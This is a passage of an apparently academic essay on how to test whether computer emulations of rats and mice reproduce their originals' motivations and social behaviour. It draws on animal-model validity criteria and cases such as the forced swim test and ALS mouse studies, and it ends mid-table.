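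A progressive ratio test is easy to run on an emulation, but the breakpoint may mean very little. The MIMIC-MJX rat was penalized for wasted energy during training. If someone added a reward for pellets, it would probably stop pressing once each pellet required enough presses, but that point would depend on the sizes of the reward and penalty that the researchers chose. A model trained only to copy presses might never stop, because no rat in its data ever had to press 50 times for a pellet. The useful comparison is between hungry and fed states, at press requirements that did not appear in training.

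A test that makes rats choose between needs is harder to pass without the right motivation. The experimenter puts a food lever at one end of a box and a water lever at the other, then tests the same rats on a day when they are short of food and on a day when they are short of water. If the rats want what they lack, their preference should reverse. A change in general activity would raise or lower pressing on both levers, and a liking for one end of the box would stay the same on both days, so neither can produce the reversal. Swapping the lever positions between rats removes any remaining effect of position. Rats are wary of unfamiliar food, so they need to have tasted both rewards beforehand. Thirsty rats eat less dry food, which makes them look less hungry than they are, but wet food reduces this problem.

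An emulation needs at least two internal variables to pass this test. A model with a single "drive" that rises with any shortage would press more on both days, but it could not select the correct lever.

Fear can compete with hunger. A mouse that crosses a bright open space to reach food may be very hungry or just not very frightened, so a drug that calms mice would make them look hungrier. The control is to measure how readily the same animals cross when there is no food on the other side.

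### Approaching, choosing and working for companions

The three-chamber test is the standard first test of sociability in mice. The test mouse first explores a box with three connected rooms. The experimenter then places an unfamiliar mouse under a wire cup in one side room and an identical empty cup in the other, and records for about ten minutes where the test mouse goes and how long it sniffs each cup. In a second round, the experimenter puts another unfamiliar mouse under the empty cup, and the test mouse can choose between it and the mouse it has just met.

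Most mice spend more time near the cup holding another mouse than near the empty cup. This alone doesn't show an interest in company, because a living animal is also more novel and has a stronger smell than an empty cup. The experimenter can put an unfamiliar object under the empty cup to match the novelty, and can replace the mouse with soiled bedding in a separate run to measure how much of the attraction is due to smell. The experimenter also has to report the number of room entries alongside the times, because a mouse that sits in the middle and one that races around the whole box can both score equally for the two cups. A frightened mouse may avoid both cups, and a separate anxiety test can help detect this.

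Even a clean result shows only that the mouse approached. Without the wire, it might have groomed the stranger or bitten it. In *Stranger-directed consolation-like behavior in mice in a test of social decision making*, Blumenthal, Kietzman and colleagues (2025) used contact with other mice as the incentive in a decision test, and unexpectedly found that their mice groomed distressed strangers. The companion's condition also changes the response. *Social contagion of pain and fear results in opposite social behaviors*, a meta-analysis, found that rodents often helped or cared for companions in pain, but fear in a companion had almost no such effect. It had only five records of helping for pain and five for fear, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The companion's state is part of *C* in the response function, so an emulation that treats every companion alike will get some of these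 cases wrong.

An experimenter can measure how much an animal values company by having it press a lever to open a door to a companion, then raising the number of presses required. The most important control is a lever that opens the same door onto an empty room, since rodents like to explore. Experimenters can vary how long the animal spends alone, much as they vary hunger in tests with food. If isolation makes a rat work harder for a companion but no harder for a food pellet, restlessness probably doesn't explain the increase.

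Neither test shows whether one particular companion matters. Prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs, are the usual subjects for that question. After a pair has lived together for a day or more, the experimenter tethers the partner at one end of a three-room box and a stranger of the same sex as the partner at the other, then lets the vole move freely, usually for three hours. Bonded voles spend most of their huddling time with the partner. (Voles bred without receptors for the hormone oxytocin can do so too, which has complicated ideas about the mechanism.)

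A vole may huddle with its partner because the stranger frightens it. The neutral middle room helps rule this out, since a vole that only feared the stranger could stay there alone. The vole may also prefer any animal that smells familiar, whether or not it is its mate, which experimenters can test by replacing the stranger with a familiar cagemate. Some tethered animals are calmer and more comfortable to lie against, but experimenters can cancel this out by using each one as the partner of one vole and the stranger for another.

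The companion an animal prefers to huddle with isn't always the one it will work hardest to reach. In lever-pressing experiments, male prairie voles huddled mostly with their own partner but worked about as hard to reach an unfamiliar female. An emulation fitted to the huddling alone could easily get the effort wrong, for instance by making males work harder to reach their partners.

Running these tests on an emulation requires a simulated companion in a simulated box, with the same position swaps and controls used with the animal. The companion needs its own scent, because mice and voles recognize each other largely by smell. A virtual world built for studying movement may give every animal the same scent or none.

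### Freeing a trapped cagemate

In the best-known test of whether rats care about each other, *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) shut one rat in a plastic tube in the middle of an arena and let its cagemate roam outside. Only the free rat could easily open the door, by tipping it over, and it had not been trained to do so. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door and did so consistently, compared with 5 of 40 control rats. The controls had an empty tube, a tube containing a toy rat, or an empty tube with a free cagemate behind a screen, so neither interest in the door nor the presence of a companion alone explains the difference.

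Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues then tried to remove the reward of company by changing the setup so that the cagemate escaped into a separate arena. Nine rats that had already learned to open the door kept opening it for about four weeks. When the tube was empty, they eventually stopped. In another experiment, rats could open two tubes, one with a cagemate and one with five chocolate chips. They opened both about equally quickly, and the freed cagemate ate an average of 1.5 of the chips.

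Critics noted that those nine rats had all learned to open the door when doing so brought company, so they might have persisted because they still expected it. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024) report in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* that two other groups found rats did not keep opening the door if doing so had released the cagemate into a distant space from the start. This favors a wish for contact over concern for the cagemate as the motive. In *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, rats that had freed companions in a series of trials went on to open an empty box too, which looks more like a learned routine than either motive.

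The second objection is that the trapped rat may not be distressed. Nugroho and colleagues locked rats in the same model of tube for most of a 20-minute session on four days. On the fifth day, with the tube open, the rats spent more time in and near it than chance would predict. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which rats pressed a lever to get back into a tube after ten minutes locked inside. Rats burrow, so they may find tubes pleasant. But these results don't show that locked-in rats feel no distress, because the rats that returned were free to leave, and a rat could like being in a tube and still hate being locked in it.

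Distress also seems to affect helping in a way that makes it hard to test whether rats help out of concern. Nugroho and colleagues describe an experiment with a much tighter cylinder, in which the trapped rats struggled and soiled themselves. The free rats avoided it. Ben-Ami Bartal's group later found that the rats with the largest stress-hormone response to seeing a cagemate trapped were the slowest to help. If helping rises with mild distress and falls with severe distress, someone who thinks rats help out of concern can explain either result after the fact. For a fair test, experimenters have to predict beforehand how distressed the trapped rat will be and whether helping will rise or fall.

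That later finding comes from *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues, 2016), whose main experiment used midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. If rats help because they catch another rat's distress, a rat that can't feel distress should not help. The numbers below are average door openings in 12 sessions.

| Injection | Trapped cagemate | Chocolate |
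|---|---|---|
| Salt water | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Midazolam, low dose | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Midazolam, high dose | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The high dose cut the freeing of cagemates from 4.0 to 1.0. The drugged rats were not too sleepy or clumsy to open a door, since both doses raised the number of openings for chocolate well above the 2.0 of rats injected with salt water. But that increase also shows that the drug affected other motives. It could have reduced the wish for company too, and the experiment could not rule this out because it had no group in which a drugged rat could open a door to a comfortable cagemate.

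Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, returned to the separated version, in which opening the door let the trapped rat out on the far side of a clear, perforated divider. In the first batch, five of eight rats regularly freed a cagemate, four of eight freed a stranger of an unfamiliar strain, and none of eight learned to open an empty tube. Rats seldom free strangers of an unfamiliar strain in the ordinary version. The rats that freed cagemates got faster over the 12 days, as rats learning a new task would. In a second batch, 31 of 56 rats regularly opened the door. When Ruzal and colleagues suppressed activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system, the rats were less friendly but still opened the door.

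This is the best evidence so far that contact is not the whole explanation. It isn't decisive, because the rats could still see and smell each other through the divider, and seeing a companion move around may itself be rewarding. It also doesn't show whether a rat is trying to help the other rat or to end its own discomfort. The 2011 paper left that question open too, concluding that rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, review both sides and conclude that rats probably have a form of empathy that falls short of the full human kind.

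How rats learn to open the door is another source of disagreement. The review *In search of prosociality in rodents* counted 37 studies that used helping tasks, 15 of which trained the animals in some way first. Training removes the worry that some rats never worked out how to open the door, but it can teach them to expect food behind it. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) trained rats to open the door, then measured how they responded when the tube was empty or baited with food before putting a cagemate inside. The rats opened the door more often and sooner when the tube held a cagemate than when it was empty.

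Someone testing an emulation does not have to settle what moves the rats. Imagine one emulation that seeks company and another that seeks to end a companion's distress:

| What is behind the door | Seeks company | Seeks to end distress |
|---|---|---|
| Trapped, distressed cagemate that can join the rat | Opens | Opens |
| Trapped, distressed cagemate that leaves to a separate space | Does not learn to open | Opens |
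| Comfortable cagemate that can join the rat | Opens | Does not learn to open |
| Nothing | Does not learn to open | Does not learn to open |

The two emulations would do equally well in the ordinary test but would behave differently in the second and third rows. The better emulation is the one that does what real rats do in every row. Laboratories disagree about what real rats do in the second row, so a tester would have to run the original animals and the emulation in matching apparatus, with the same training, instead of taking the target behavior from a published paper.

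### Tests that a model cannot take

Many emulations lack the parts that these experiments act on.

| What the model lacks | What a tester can still run | What a tester cannot run |
|---|---|---|
| Variables for hunger and thirst | Progressive ratio in one fixed state; devaluation by illness, if the model can feel ill and learn | Devaluation by feeding to fullness; hungry against fed; food against water |
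| The ability to learn after training | Tests that change hunger or thirst; approach to a companion | Taste aversion; short against long practice; learning to free a cagemate |
| Memory for individuals | Companion against empty cup | Partner against stranger |
| A simulated partner | All the food tests | All the social tests |
| A partner that can be in distress | Approach; partner preference | Freeing a trapped cagemate |

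If nothing in a model represents hunger, the model will predict the same behavior whether the original is hungry or fed. That prediction is wrong wherever hunger changes what the original does, so the tester can mark it as a failure without running anything. If the model includes no partner, however, it makes no prediction about partners, and its social dispositions are unknown.

Adding a hunger input later does not help if all the training recordings show well-fed rats, just as a blood sodium input would not have helped with the salt lever. The training data have to include animals at several levels of hunger, and the tester has to withhold some interventions, such as devaluation, from training to check whether the model has learned more than the cases it was shown.

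In a social test, the emulation needs a simulated partner, and the tester must choose what controls it. A recording of a real mouse would not react when the emulation approached. A second copy of the emulation would react, but it would share any flaws, such as being too timid, so the tester could not tell how the emulation would treat a normal mouse. *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research* proposes using robotic mice in behavior tests, including tests of helping. A robot that follows fixed rules could meet the real mouse, and a simulated version of the robot could meet the emulation, so that both faced the same partner. The tester would first need to check that real mice treat the robot as a mouse.

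## Applying the validity criteria of animal disease models

When a tester runs these experiments on an animal and its emulation, some similarities between the two sets of results matter more than others. Psychiatric researchers have argued about a similar problem since the 1960s. They study depression in rats, which cannot report how they feel, so they need some other reason to think that a listless rat's condition resembles human depression.

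### From McKinney and Bunney to Willner

The earliest list of criteria, from 1964, covered quick laboratory screens for new drugs and valued qualities such as speed and simplicity. William McKinney and William Bunney published the first criteria for animal models proper in 1969, according to Belzung and Lemoine's *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders* (2011). Later papers usually say that McKinney and Bunney required a model to share the illness's causes, symptoms, biochemistry and response to treatment. Belzung and Lemoine found that the original paper listed five criteria, of which only two, symptoms and response to treatment, match the later accounts. The other three were that the changes in behavior be measurable, that observers agree about them and that other researchers can reproduce them.

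Willner (1984), in *The validity of animal models of depression*, rejected two of the four criteria on the better-known list. These required a model to match the causes and biochemistry of depression, which researchers were still trying to discover. Willner proposed judging models on three kinds of validity instead. Predictive validity is the success of predictions made from the model, face validity is its resemblance to the illness, and construct validity is the strength of the theory behind the model.

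Construct validity came from psychological testing. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Researchers can check some tests against an independent measure. For example, they can compare scores on a test for selecting pilots with how well people later fly. No such measure exists for anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe construct validity as the committee's chief innovation. To establish it, researchers work out what a theory of the trait implies about other measurements and check whether the scores fit. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed this advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

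Willner gave each kind of validity five criteria:

| Validity | Willner's criteria for a model of depression |
|---|---|
| Predictive | It responds to effective treatments; these include drugs of different types; it misses none of them (no errors of omission); it does not respond to useless ones (no errors of commission); stronger drugs in patients are stronger in the model |
| Face | Treatment works only, or works better, when it continues for some time; the model resembles depression in several ways; these are specific to depression; they occur together in some real group of patients; the model has no features that patients lack |
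| Construct | The animal's behavior has a clear interpretation; so does the feature of depression that it represents; the two are homologous, meaning the same trait in both species; evidence links that feature to depression; so does theory |

Willner then reviewed 18 models. Five were not claimed to resemble depression, so he could assess them only for predictive validity. He could assess seven for predictive and face validity, and six potentially for all three. One of the five was based on the finding that antidepressants stop rats from killing mice. It distinguished antidepressants from other drugs only moderately well, because stimulants and some antihistamines also stop the killing.

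He also gave each model up to three points for each kind of validity, but warned that the scale was ad hoc. No model scored more than 5 out of 9. In one model that scored 5, rats went through three weeks of varied stresses, such as shocks, cold water and reversed day and night. Afterward, the rats no longer became more active in response to loud noise and bright light, and they did not drink more when their water was sweet. Most antidepressants restored the reaction to noise and light, while an antihistamine and a stimulant did not. But one effective antidepressant failed to restore it, which is an error of omission.

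Some models correctly identified antidepressants for a reason unrelated to depression. Most antidepressants strengthen the effects of amphetamine in animals, and researchers had used this effect to screen drugs. It seems to occur because the drugs slow the breakdown of amphetamine in the liver, so more of it reaches the brain. Willner gave this model no points. Other drugs that slow the breakdown also passed the test, and newer antidepressants that don't slow it failed.

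The learned helplessness model had a different weakness. Animals that have received shocks they could not control later fail to escape shocks even when they can. They also move less, eat less and fight less, which looks much like depression. Willner objected that the full combination doesn't match any known group of patients. For instance, the animals' passivity suggested a severe form of bipolar depression, but they were also anxious, and such patients usually were not. The model still got 4 points, but Willner put it among the problematic ones. An emulation could fail in the same way if it copied many of its original's traits but combined them in a way no real animal does.

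Errors of commission are easy to overlook in an emulation. Suppose 10 interventions make real rats press less for food and 10 others don't. An emulation that presses less after 9 of the first 10 is right in 90% of those cases. But if it also presses less after 6 of the others, it is right in only 13 of all 20.

Willner's test of drug strength also applies to emulations. He ranked drugs by their usual dose in patients and by their strength in the model, then calculated how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. Only the forced swim test showed statistically significant agreement, at 0.58. Most antidepressants work at similar doses, so there was little difference to detect. Someone testing an emulation can choose interventions that differ widely, such as 2, 12 and 24 hours without food, and check whether their effects come in the right order.

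### Nine criteria for an emulation

Belzung and Lemoine thought Willner's construct validity combined too many things, including theories about an illness's causes, course and biology. They traced how an animal gets ill and recovers, and assigned a criterion to each step. Early experience makes an animal vulnerable, a later event makes it ill, an internal process produces the symptoms, and treatment reduces them. This gave nine criteria in five groups. The questions in the last column adapt the criteria to an emulation.

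| Group | Criterion | What has to be similar | Question for an emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homological | Species | The species | Does the model have the body, senses and needs of the original's species? |
| | Strain | The genetic strain | Does it have the inherited tendencies of the original's strain, such as a strong reaction to stress? |
| Pathogenic | Ontopathogenic | Early experiences that create vulnerability | Do early experiences, such as separation from the mother, shape its later reactions as they shape the original's? |
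| | Triggering | Adult events that bring on the illness | Does it face the same kinds of hardship as the original, such as defeat by a rival? |
| Mechanistic | Mechanistic | The cognitive or biological process behind the symptoms | Does the same kind of internal process produce its behavior? |
| Face | Ethological | Behavior | Does it eat, explore and approach others as the original does? |
| | Biomarker | Biological signs | Do its internal signals, such as a simulated stress hormone, rise and fall when the original's do? |
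| Predictive | Induction | The effect of triggering events on behavior and biological signs | Do the events that make the original withdrawn also make the emulation withdrawn? |
| | Remission | The effect of treatment on behavior and biological signs | Does whatever ends the original's withdrawal, such as a drug or new company, also end the emulation's? |

Similarity here means similarity of function. A cat frightens a mouse and a white bear frightens a person, so Belzung and Lemoine would count the two as equivalent threats. By the same reasoning, a virtual cat can be a column of numbers if it affects the virtual mouse as a cat affects a mouse. A visually detailed virtual cat would not be equivalent if the virtual mouse responded to it as it would to a harmless object.

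A model can meet one validity criterion without meeting another. Lactate and caffeine can bring on panic attacks in people, so an animal that panics after receiving them has induction validity even if nobody knows the mechanism. Removing a rat's olfactory bulbs, which first process smell, produces some of the brain changes found in depression, but the model lacks induction validity because losing the sense of smell does not make people depressed. An emulation might withdraw when its companion disappears yet have nothing inside it that works like attachment, and checking this requires tests of its mechanism.

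Belzung and Lemoine say their criteria do not apply unchanged to models of normal emotions, for which pathogenic validity, for example, is probably irrelevant. Most emulations represent healthy animals, so "illness" in the criteria has to be replaced with "any lasting change in a disposition". Even then, the question about early experience is hard to test. Rats separated from their mothers for three hours a day during their first two weeks show depression-like behavior as adults. An emulation fitted to recordings of adults may reproduce the effects of harmful early experience, but it had no infancy of its own, so a tester cannot improve its early experience and see what changes.

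The nine criteria also omit Willner's requirement that the process in the model be a crucial feature of the illness. This requirement is worth keeping for emulations, because an emulation could score well on grooming, sleep and startle and still be useless for predicting how it would treat a weaker animal.

### Which criterion matters most

Researchers disagree on how to rank the criteria. Belzung and Lemoine report that Geyer and Markou, in *Animal Models of Psychiatric Disorders*, consider predictive validity the crucial one, whereas Martin Sarter and John Bruno put construct validity well above predictive and face validity. Belzung and Lemoine suspect that such disagreements come partly from differing definitions. For example, Willner's predictive validity concerned only the effects of drugs, while Geyer and Markou's covers any prediction about people based on the animal's performance.

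A tester who ranks predictive validity first can treat the emulation as a black box, without a theory of hunger or attachment. The tester tries interventions that were not in the training data and passes the emulation if it responds as the original did. But success with five new feeding schedules is weak evidence about how the emulation would respond to illness or a frightening companion, because the model may only have learned to interpolate between feeding schedules it had seen.

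A tester who ranks construct validity first starts from a theory of the disposition. If hunger is one state with many effects, a day without food should make the emulation press a lever more, eat more and accept a more bitter taste. A full meal should reverse all three effects, and thirst should not produce them. An emulation that shows this whole pattern gives the tester some reason to trust it in a new situation where hunger matters. But the theory may be wrong. Willner had little confidence in the theories of depression available in 1984. Theories of hunger are better established, but theories of loyalty or mercy may not be.

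The choice depends largely on what the model is for, as Geyer and Markou also argue. Maximino, Arndt and van der Staay (2019), in *Animal Models*, say that a test for screening drugs needs only predictive validity, while a model meant to explain a disorder also needs face and construct validity. They add that theorists rank construct validity higher, but most researchers judge a model by whether it responds to the right drugs. This reasoning can become circular. Researchers often describe a behavior in a maze as anxiety because anti-anxiety drugs reduce it, then cite the drugs' effect as evidence that the maze measures anxiety. A modeler would make the same mistake by naming an input "hunger" because raising it makes the virtual rat eat, then citing the eating as evidence that the rat gets hungry.

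Predictive validity on a wide range of known drugs may be enough for an emulation that screens appetite suppressants. An emulation of a person that someone plans to run at high speed or give power over others needs more, because nobody can first test the original under those conditions. Trust in such an emulation has to rest more on construct validity, and the theories needed to establish it are among the weakest.

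### Shared ancestry and training to match

These criteria were written for animals, and rats and people inherited much of their brains and bodies from common ancestors. A stressed rat that loses interest in sugar water hasn't been trained to act like a depressed patient, so the resemblance is some evidence of a shared cause. An emulation has no such ancestry and is trained to resemble the original, so it would probably match the recordings whether or not it had the disposition that produced the recorded behavior.

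Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on the odds of a claim, shows how much difference this makes:

odds after the match = odds before × *P*(match if the disposition is present) / *P*(match if it is absent)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds are even before the test. A rat might match with probability 0.8 if it shares the patient's loss of pleasure and 0.2 if it doesn't. The ratio is 4, so a match raises the probability that the disposition is present from 50% to 80%. An emulation trained on recordings of the behavior might match with probability 0.98 if it has the disposition and 0.95 if it doesn't. The ratio is about 1.03, so a match raises the probability only to 51%. A match on a held-out intervention could be as informative as the rat's if a model without the disposition would usually fail to match.

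Researchers tune animal models too, which narrows the contrast with emulations. *Validating Animal Models* (Atanasova, 2015) describes how researchers adjust a model until it reproduces what they already know about the human condition, and only then use it to learn something new. However, they can choose the strain, the stress and the measurement, while training can adjust every connection in a network. A rat also has many traits that nobody tuned, including a working appetite.

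*Virtually Impossible* (Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues) illustrates the danger with a pocket watch. After watching its hands for a few hours, a programmer could write a few lines of code that move three hands on a screen at the same speeds. The copy would look perfect, but it wouldn't tick, lose accuracy with wear or react to a strong magnet. It would also keep running after several days, when the real watch would have stopped unless someone wound it. A network fitted to film of a well-fed mouse could fail similarly, by behaving as usual when the food runs out.

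Kugele and colleagues oppose using virtual humans as stand-ins for real people in psychology experiments. They argue that researchers would first have to show that the two are similar enough in five respects: the processes that determine what they do next, their surroundings and bodily experience, their evolutionary and personal history, their social and cultural setting, and institutions such as courts and schools. They don't think anyone can currently show this. They note that even shared ancestry often isn't enough, since fewer than 8% of promising cancer treatments developed in animals have led to successful treatments for people.

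Their case is strongest for an emulation of a whole person. It assumes that minds depend deeply on bodies and surroundings, so it will be less persuasive to someone who thinks of the mind as software that could run anywhere. It is also weaker for a laboratory mouse, which has no human institutions such as courts and whose entire physical and social world may be a cage, some bedding and three cagemates. Researchers could simulate much of that world, although the smells would be difficult. Evolutionary history remains a problem, because the mouse has inherited reactions to dangers it has never met, and a recording made in a safe cage does not show them.

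### Comparing an emulation with its own original

An emulation has two advantages over an animal model. First, a mouse and its emulation can take the same test, so the tester can compare their lever presses directly. Researchers using an animal model have to compare a rodent with human patients, and the measures rarely correspond. Belzung and Lemoine, for example, suggest nest building as the rodent counterpart of a person's daily activities, which is debatable. Second, the tester can use causes as a criterion. Willner could not do so because nobody knew what made patients depressed, but an experimenter who isolates a mouse for a week knows what happened to it and can do the same to the emulation.

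The tester can also copy the emulation, so that every experiment starts from an identical state. A real rat that has learned an aversion to sugar water carries it into the next experiment. With an emulation, the tester can withhold food from one copy, make another ill and remove a third's companion. If the model includes randomness, the tester can run each copy many times and measure how much of the variation is due to chance.

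These repetitions don't make up for a shortage of real animals. Suppose 8 mice press an average of 20 times a minute, with a standard deviation of 6, and the emulation's runs vary just as much. With *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(6²/8 + 6²/*n*)

This is 3.0 presses for 8 runs and 2.1 for a million. Past a certain point, only more mice would make the comparison more precise. The runs also all come from one model, so if training made it represent hunger incorrectly, every run will have the same error.

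When an emulation copies one mouse, the original animal limits how much testing is possible, because it may learn from the first test or be upset by it and so respond differently to the second. Testers can use littermates or mice of the same inbred strain for some of the experiments, but they then learn less about what sets the original mouse apart.

### Whether validation is possible at all

Some philosophers doubt that researchers can validate even ordinary animal models. Atanasova's paper is a reply to Jacqueline Sullivan, who argued that experimental neurobiology was in crisis. Laboratories simplify their experiments to get the same result every time, but Sullivan thought this reliability came with less validity, because learning about the world outside the laboratory requires more complex experiments. Laboratories also use different procedures, so a finding from one may not hold in another.

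Atanasova answers that the variety is useful. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske had argued in 1959 that reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones. On this view, many simple experiments can together establish validity if their results converge, even if none of them reproduces the complexity of the outside world. In one of Atanasova's examples, six American laboratories used the same behavioral tests to measure the effects of two toxic substances. Results for untreated animals differed between laboratories, but the tests detected the substances' effects about equally well in all of them. This is a good reason to compare how much an emulation and its original each change from their own baselines, as well as comparing their raw numbers.

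Researchers can also calibrate an instrument by checking it against something already known. Atanasova describes a test in which young chicks spend two hours alone. The chicks call loudly at first, which researchers treat as anxiety. Within 25 minutes the calling falls by about half, which they treat as something like depression. The researchers gave the chicks two anti-anxiety drugs and three antidepressants. In the early phase, all the drugs except one antidepressant reduced the calling. The researchers counted this exception as a correct result because that drug does not help people with a similar kind of panic. In the later phase, chicks given any of the three antidepressants called more. Testers of an emulation should commit to their explanations for exceptions before they see the data, because this makes the explanations more convincing.

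Developers of an emulation also have to keep the interventions they calibrate it with separate from the held-out ones that validate it.

Convergence between tests can mislead when the tests share a source of error. If a virtual rat's legs tire too quickly, it will give up early on the food lever, the water lever and the door to its companion, and so appear poorly motivated on all three tests. A test that needs hardly any movement, such as measuring how much the rat drinks from a spout next to its mouth, would be better independent evidence than another lever test.

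## How animal models that met the criteria misled researchers

Four kinds of animal research that seemed well founded led researchers to wrong or overconfident conclusions, and someone testing an emulation could repeat each mistake. When Willner checked whether the drugs that are strongest in patients were also strongest in each model of depression, only the forced swim test showed significant agreement. Mice carrying a human mutation for the nerve disease ALS seemed even better founded, since they share a cause with some patients and become paralyzed as patients do. Laboratories took great care to make their tests of mouse behavior repeatable. Decades of drug experiments suggested that prairie voles need a particular hormone receptor to form a bond.

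### The forced swim test

A researcher puts a rat in a water-filled cylinder whose walls it cannot climb. The rat swims, dives and struggles, then increasingly floats, moving only enough to keep its head up. The researcher lifts it out after 15 minutes. When the researcher returns it to the water the next day, it soon floats again. Porsolt and colleagues, who introduced the test in the late 1970s, interpreted the floating as despair. Antidepressants made rats float less, so drug companies began using the test to look for new antidepressants.

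*Coping with the Forced Swim Stressor* recounts that Hawkins and colleagues objected almost immediately. They accepted the test as a way to screen drugs, but they thought a floating rat was sensibly saving energy. The rats also defecated less on the second day, which suggested that they were less afraid, perhaps because someone had rescued them on the first. Porsolt replied that electroshock, which can help patients when drugs fail, also reduced floating. He conceded that the procedure was "not a model for depression in the rat" and claimed only that it captured some aspects of depressed mood. The electroshock result made the test more credible as a screen, but it was weak evidence that floating rats were in despair, because a treatment could also change how a rat copes with being stuck.

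Defenders of the swim test mostly rely on its record as a screen. *Investigation of Potential Therapeutic Effects of New Rapid-Acting Antidepressant Drugs* distinguishes screening tests, which use ordinary healthy animals, from models of depression, and says that only substances that do well in screening are tried in the models. *Antidepressant effects of novel positive allosteric modulators of Trk-receptor mediated signaling* credits the swim test with high predictive validity because it responds to all types of antidepressant treatment. But that record comes from treatments researchers already knew about. Also, a single dose can reduce floating, while patients usually have to take antidepressants for weeks before they feel better. The rat's quick response may reflect an early effect that the known drugs share, and a new drug could have that effect without the later benefit.

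Emily Trunnell and Constança Carvalho examined how well the swim test had performed on new compounds. PETA (2021), the animal rights group that employs Trunnell, says the data came from 15 large drug companies, which had given 109 compounds to more than 15,000 animals. About 30 of the compounds (28%) had been investigated as antidepressants in people. The test appeared to correctly predict a benefit for three of them, but none was approved for any type of depression.

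This poor record doesn't establish the test's accuracy, because nobody knows how the other 70% or so of the compounds would have done in patients. Companies also abandon drugs because of side effects or cost, so a lack of approval doesn't prove that a drug was ineffective. Compounds that do badly in a screen seldom reach patients, which makes it hard to count the good drugs that the test rejected. PETA campaigns against the test, so an independent replication would be valuable.

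More recent work partly supports these doubts. Brandwein, Leenaars and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the evolution of the forced swim test*, warn that disagreement over what floating means may lower the test's predictive validity by producing false positives. Psychedelic drugs, which researchers are now studying as treatments for depression, have given inconsistent results in the test. *Preclinical models for evaluating psychedelics in the treatment of major depressive disorder* suggests several possible reasons, including differences in the strain of animal, the timing of the test and the animals' earlier experience of it. The inconsistent results fit the idea that the test mainly detects drugs similar to older antidepressants, but they don't prove it.

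Whether regulators accept the test depends on the country and the purpose. In 2023 the Animals in Science Committee, which advises the UK government, concluded that the test might be justifiable for screening antidepressants and studying the biology of stress, but that its predictive validity still needed confirming. The committee did not think the test was justified as a model of depression or for studying anxiety, according to the University of Bristol's *Animals in Science Committee review of the forced swim test*, which defends the university's own use of the test in stress research. Lord Sharpe, then a Home Office minister, went further in his reply, *Letter from Lord Sharpe of Epsom*, saying he had asked colleagues to consider how to bring about a complete ban in the near future. In 2025 his successor, Lord Hanson, told campaigners that the Home Office intended to grant no more licenses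 and that the last ones would expire in 2028. PETA UK, which reported the meeting in *Good News! Minister Signals End for Forced Swim Test in the UK*, was still hoping to get this in writing. That November, the government's strategy for replacing animal tests put the swim test in a middle group that needs further development, according to the Alliance for Human Relevant Science (2025).

Other countries still allow the forced swim test. The NHMRC, Australia's main funder of medical research, requires a compelling justification from anyone who wants to use it. In the United States, *Forced Swim Test* (2025), a West Virginia University policy revised that September, still states that researchers consider a floating animal to have "given up". These decisions are only partly about accuracy. *Validity arguments on the legitimacy and ethics of the forced swim test* (Han, 2026) points out that debates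 about animal models mix scientific questions with practical, social and ethical ones. Whether a country bans or licenses the test therefore doesn't show how well it predicts.

A tester could repeat both halves of this mistake with an emulation, starting with the label. A virtual rat with a penalty for wasting energy, like the MIMIC-MJX rat's, might well learn to float in simulated water it could not escape, because swimming gained it nothing. If the tester then reduced the penalty, the rat would swim for longer, and the tester could report that it had despaired and that an antidepressant had helped. Recording the result as "minutes spent floating" would avoid this. The tester could then check for other signs of despair, such as a loss of interest in sugar water after the swim.

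The second half is calibrating on cases that are too similar. Suppose a developer wants to show that a virtual mouse has a realistic appetite, and picks five interventions that make real mice eat less, all of which happen to work by filling the stomach. A model whose only internal variable is stomach fullness passes every time. The developer then uses it to screen appetite suppressants that act on the brain, and the virtual mouse keeps eating at every dose. A sixth way of filling the stomach would have added almost nothing to the test, but one intervention that reduced appetite by another route would have exposed the problem.

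### Drugs that helped ALS mice

ALS destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. A mutation in a gene called SOD1 causes about 3% of cases, and the standard mouse model carries about 23 copies of the mutated human gene. These mice become paralyzed and die at about 134 days. By 2008 at least 50 publications had reported treatments that extended the mice's lives. Only one of those treatments, riluzole, had also helped patients, and it prolonged life by perhaps two months.

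Meanwhile, the ALS Therapy Development Institute, a laboratory in Massachusetts, had tested more than 70 drugs on 18,000 of these mice. It found none that worked, although others had reported success with several of them. Scott, Kranz and colleagues (2008), in *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model*, used the institute's records to find out why. They took the lifespans of more than 2,000 mice that had received no drug, had a computer pick two small groups at random, and labeled one group "treated". Any difference in average lifespan between the groups had to be due to chance. They repeated this thousands of times and counted how often the difference exceeded 5% in either direction.

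With four mice per group, chance produced an apparent difference in survival in 58% of these simulated studies. Some of the mice had died of infections or injuries instead of ALS, and a few had lost copies of the mutated gene and lived for about 195 days. Excluding both kinds reduced the figure to 36%. Mice from the same litter tend to die at similar ages, so dividing littermates evenly between the groups reduced it further, to 30%. With both exclusions and at least 24 mice per group, such differences almost disappeared. But about 60% of the published studies that Scott and colleagues reviewed used between five and ten mice per group, and most did not mention exclusions or litters. Of 81 published effects, 69 were small enough for noise to explain.

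Scott and colleagues then retested eight of the treatments in larger, matched groups. The table shows six of them.

| Treatment | Mice per group, original study | Increase in lifespan, original study | Mice per group, retest | Increase in lifespan, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 (experimental compound) | 24 and 28 | 49% | 40 | 1.9% |
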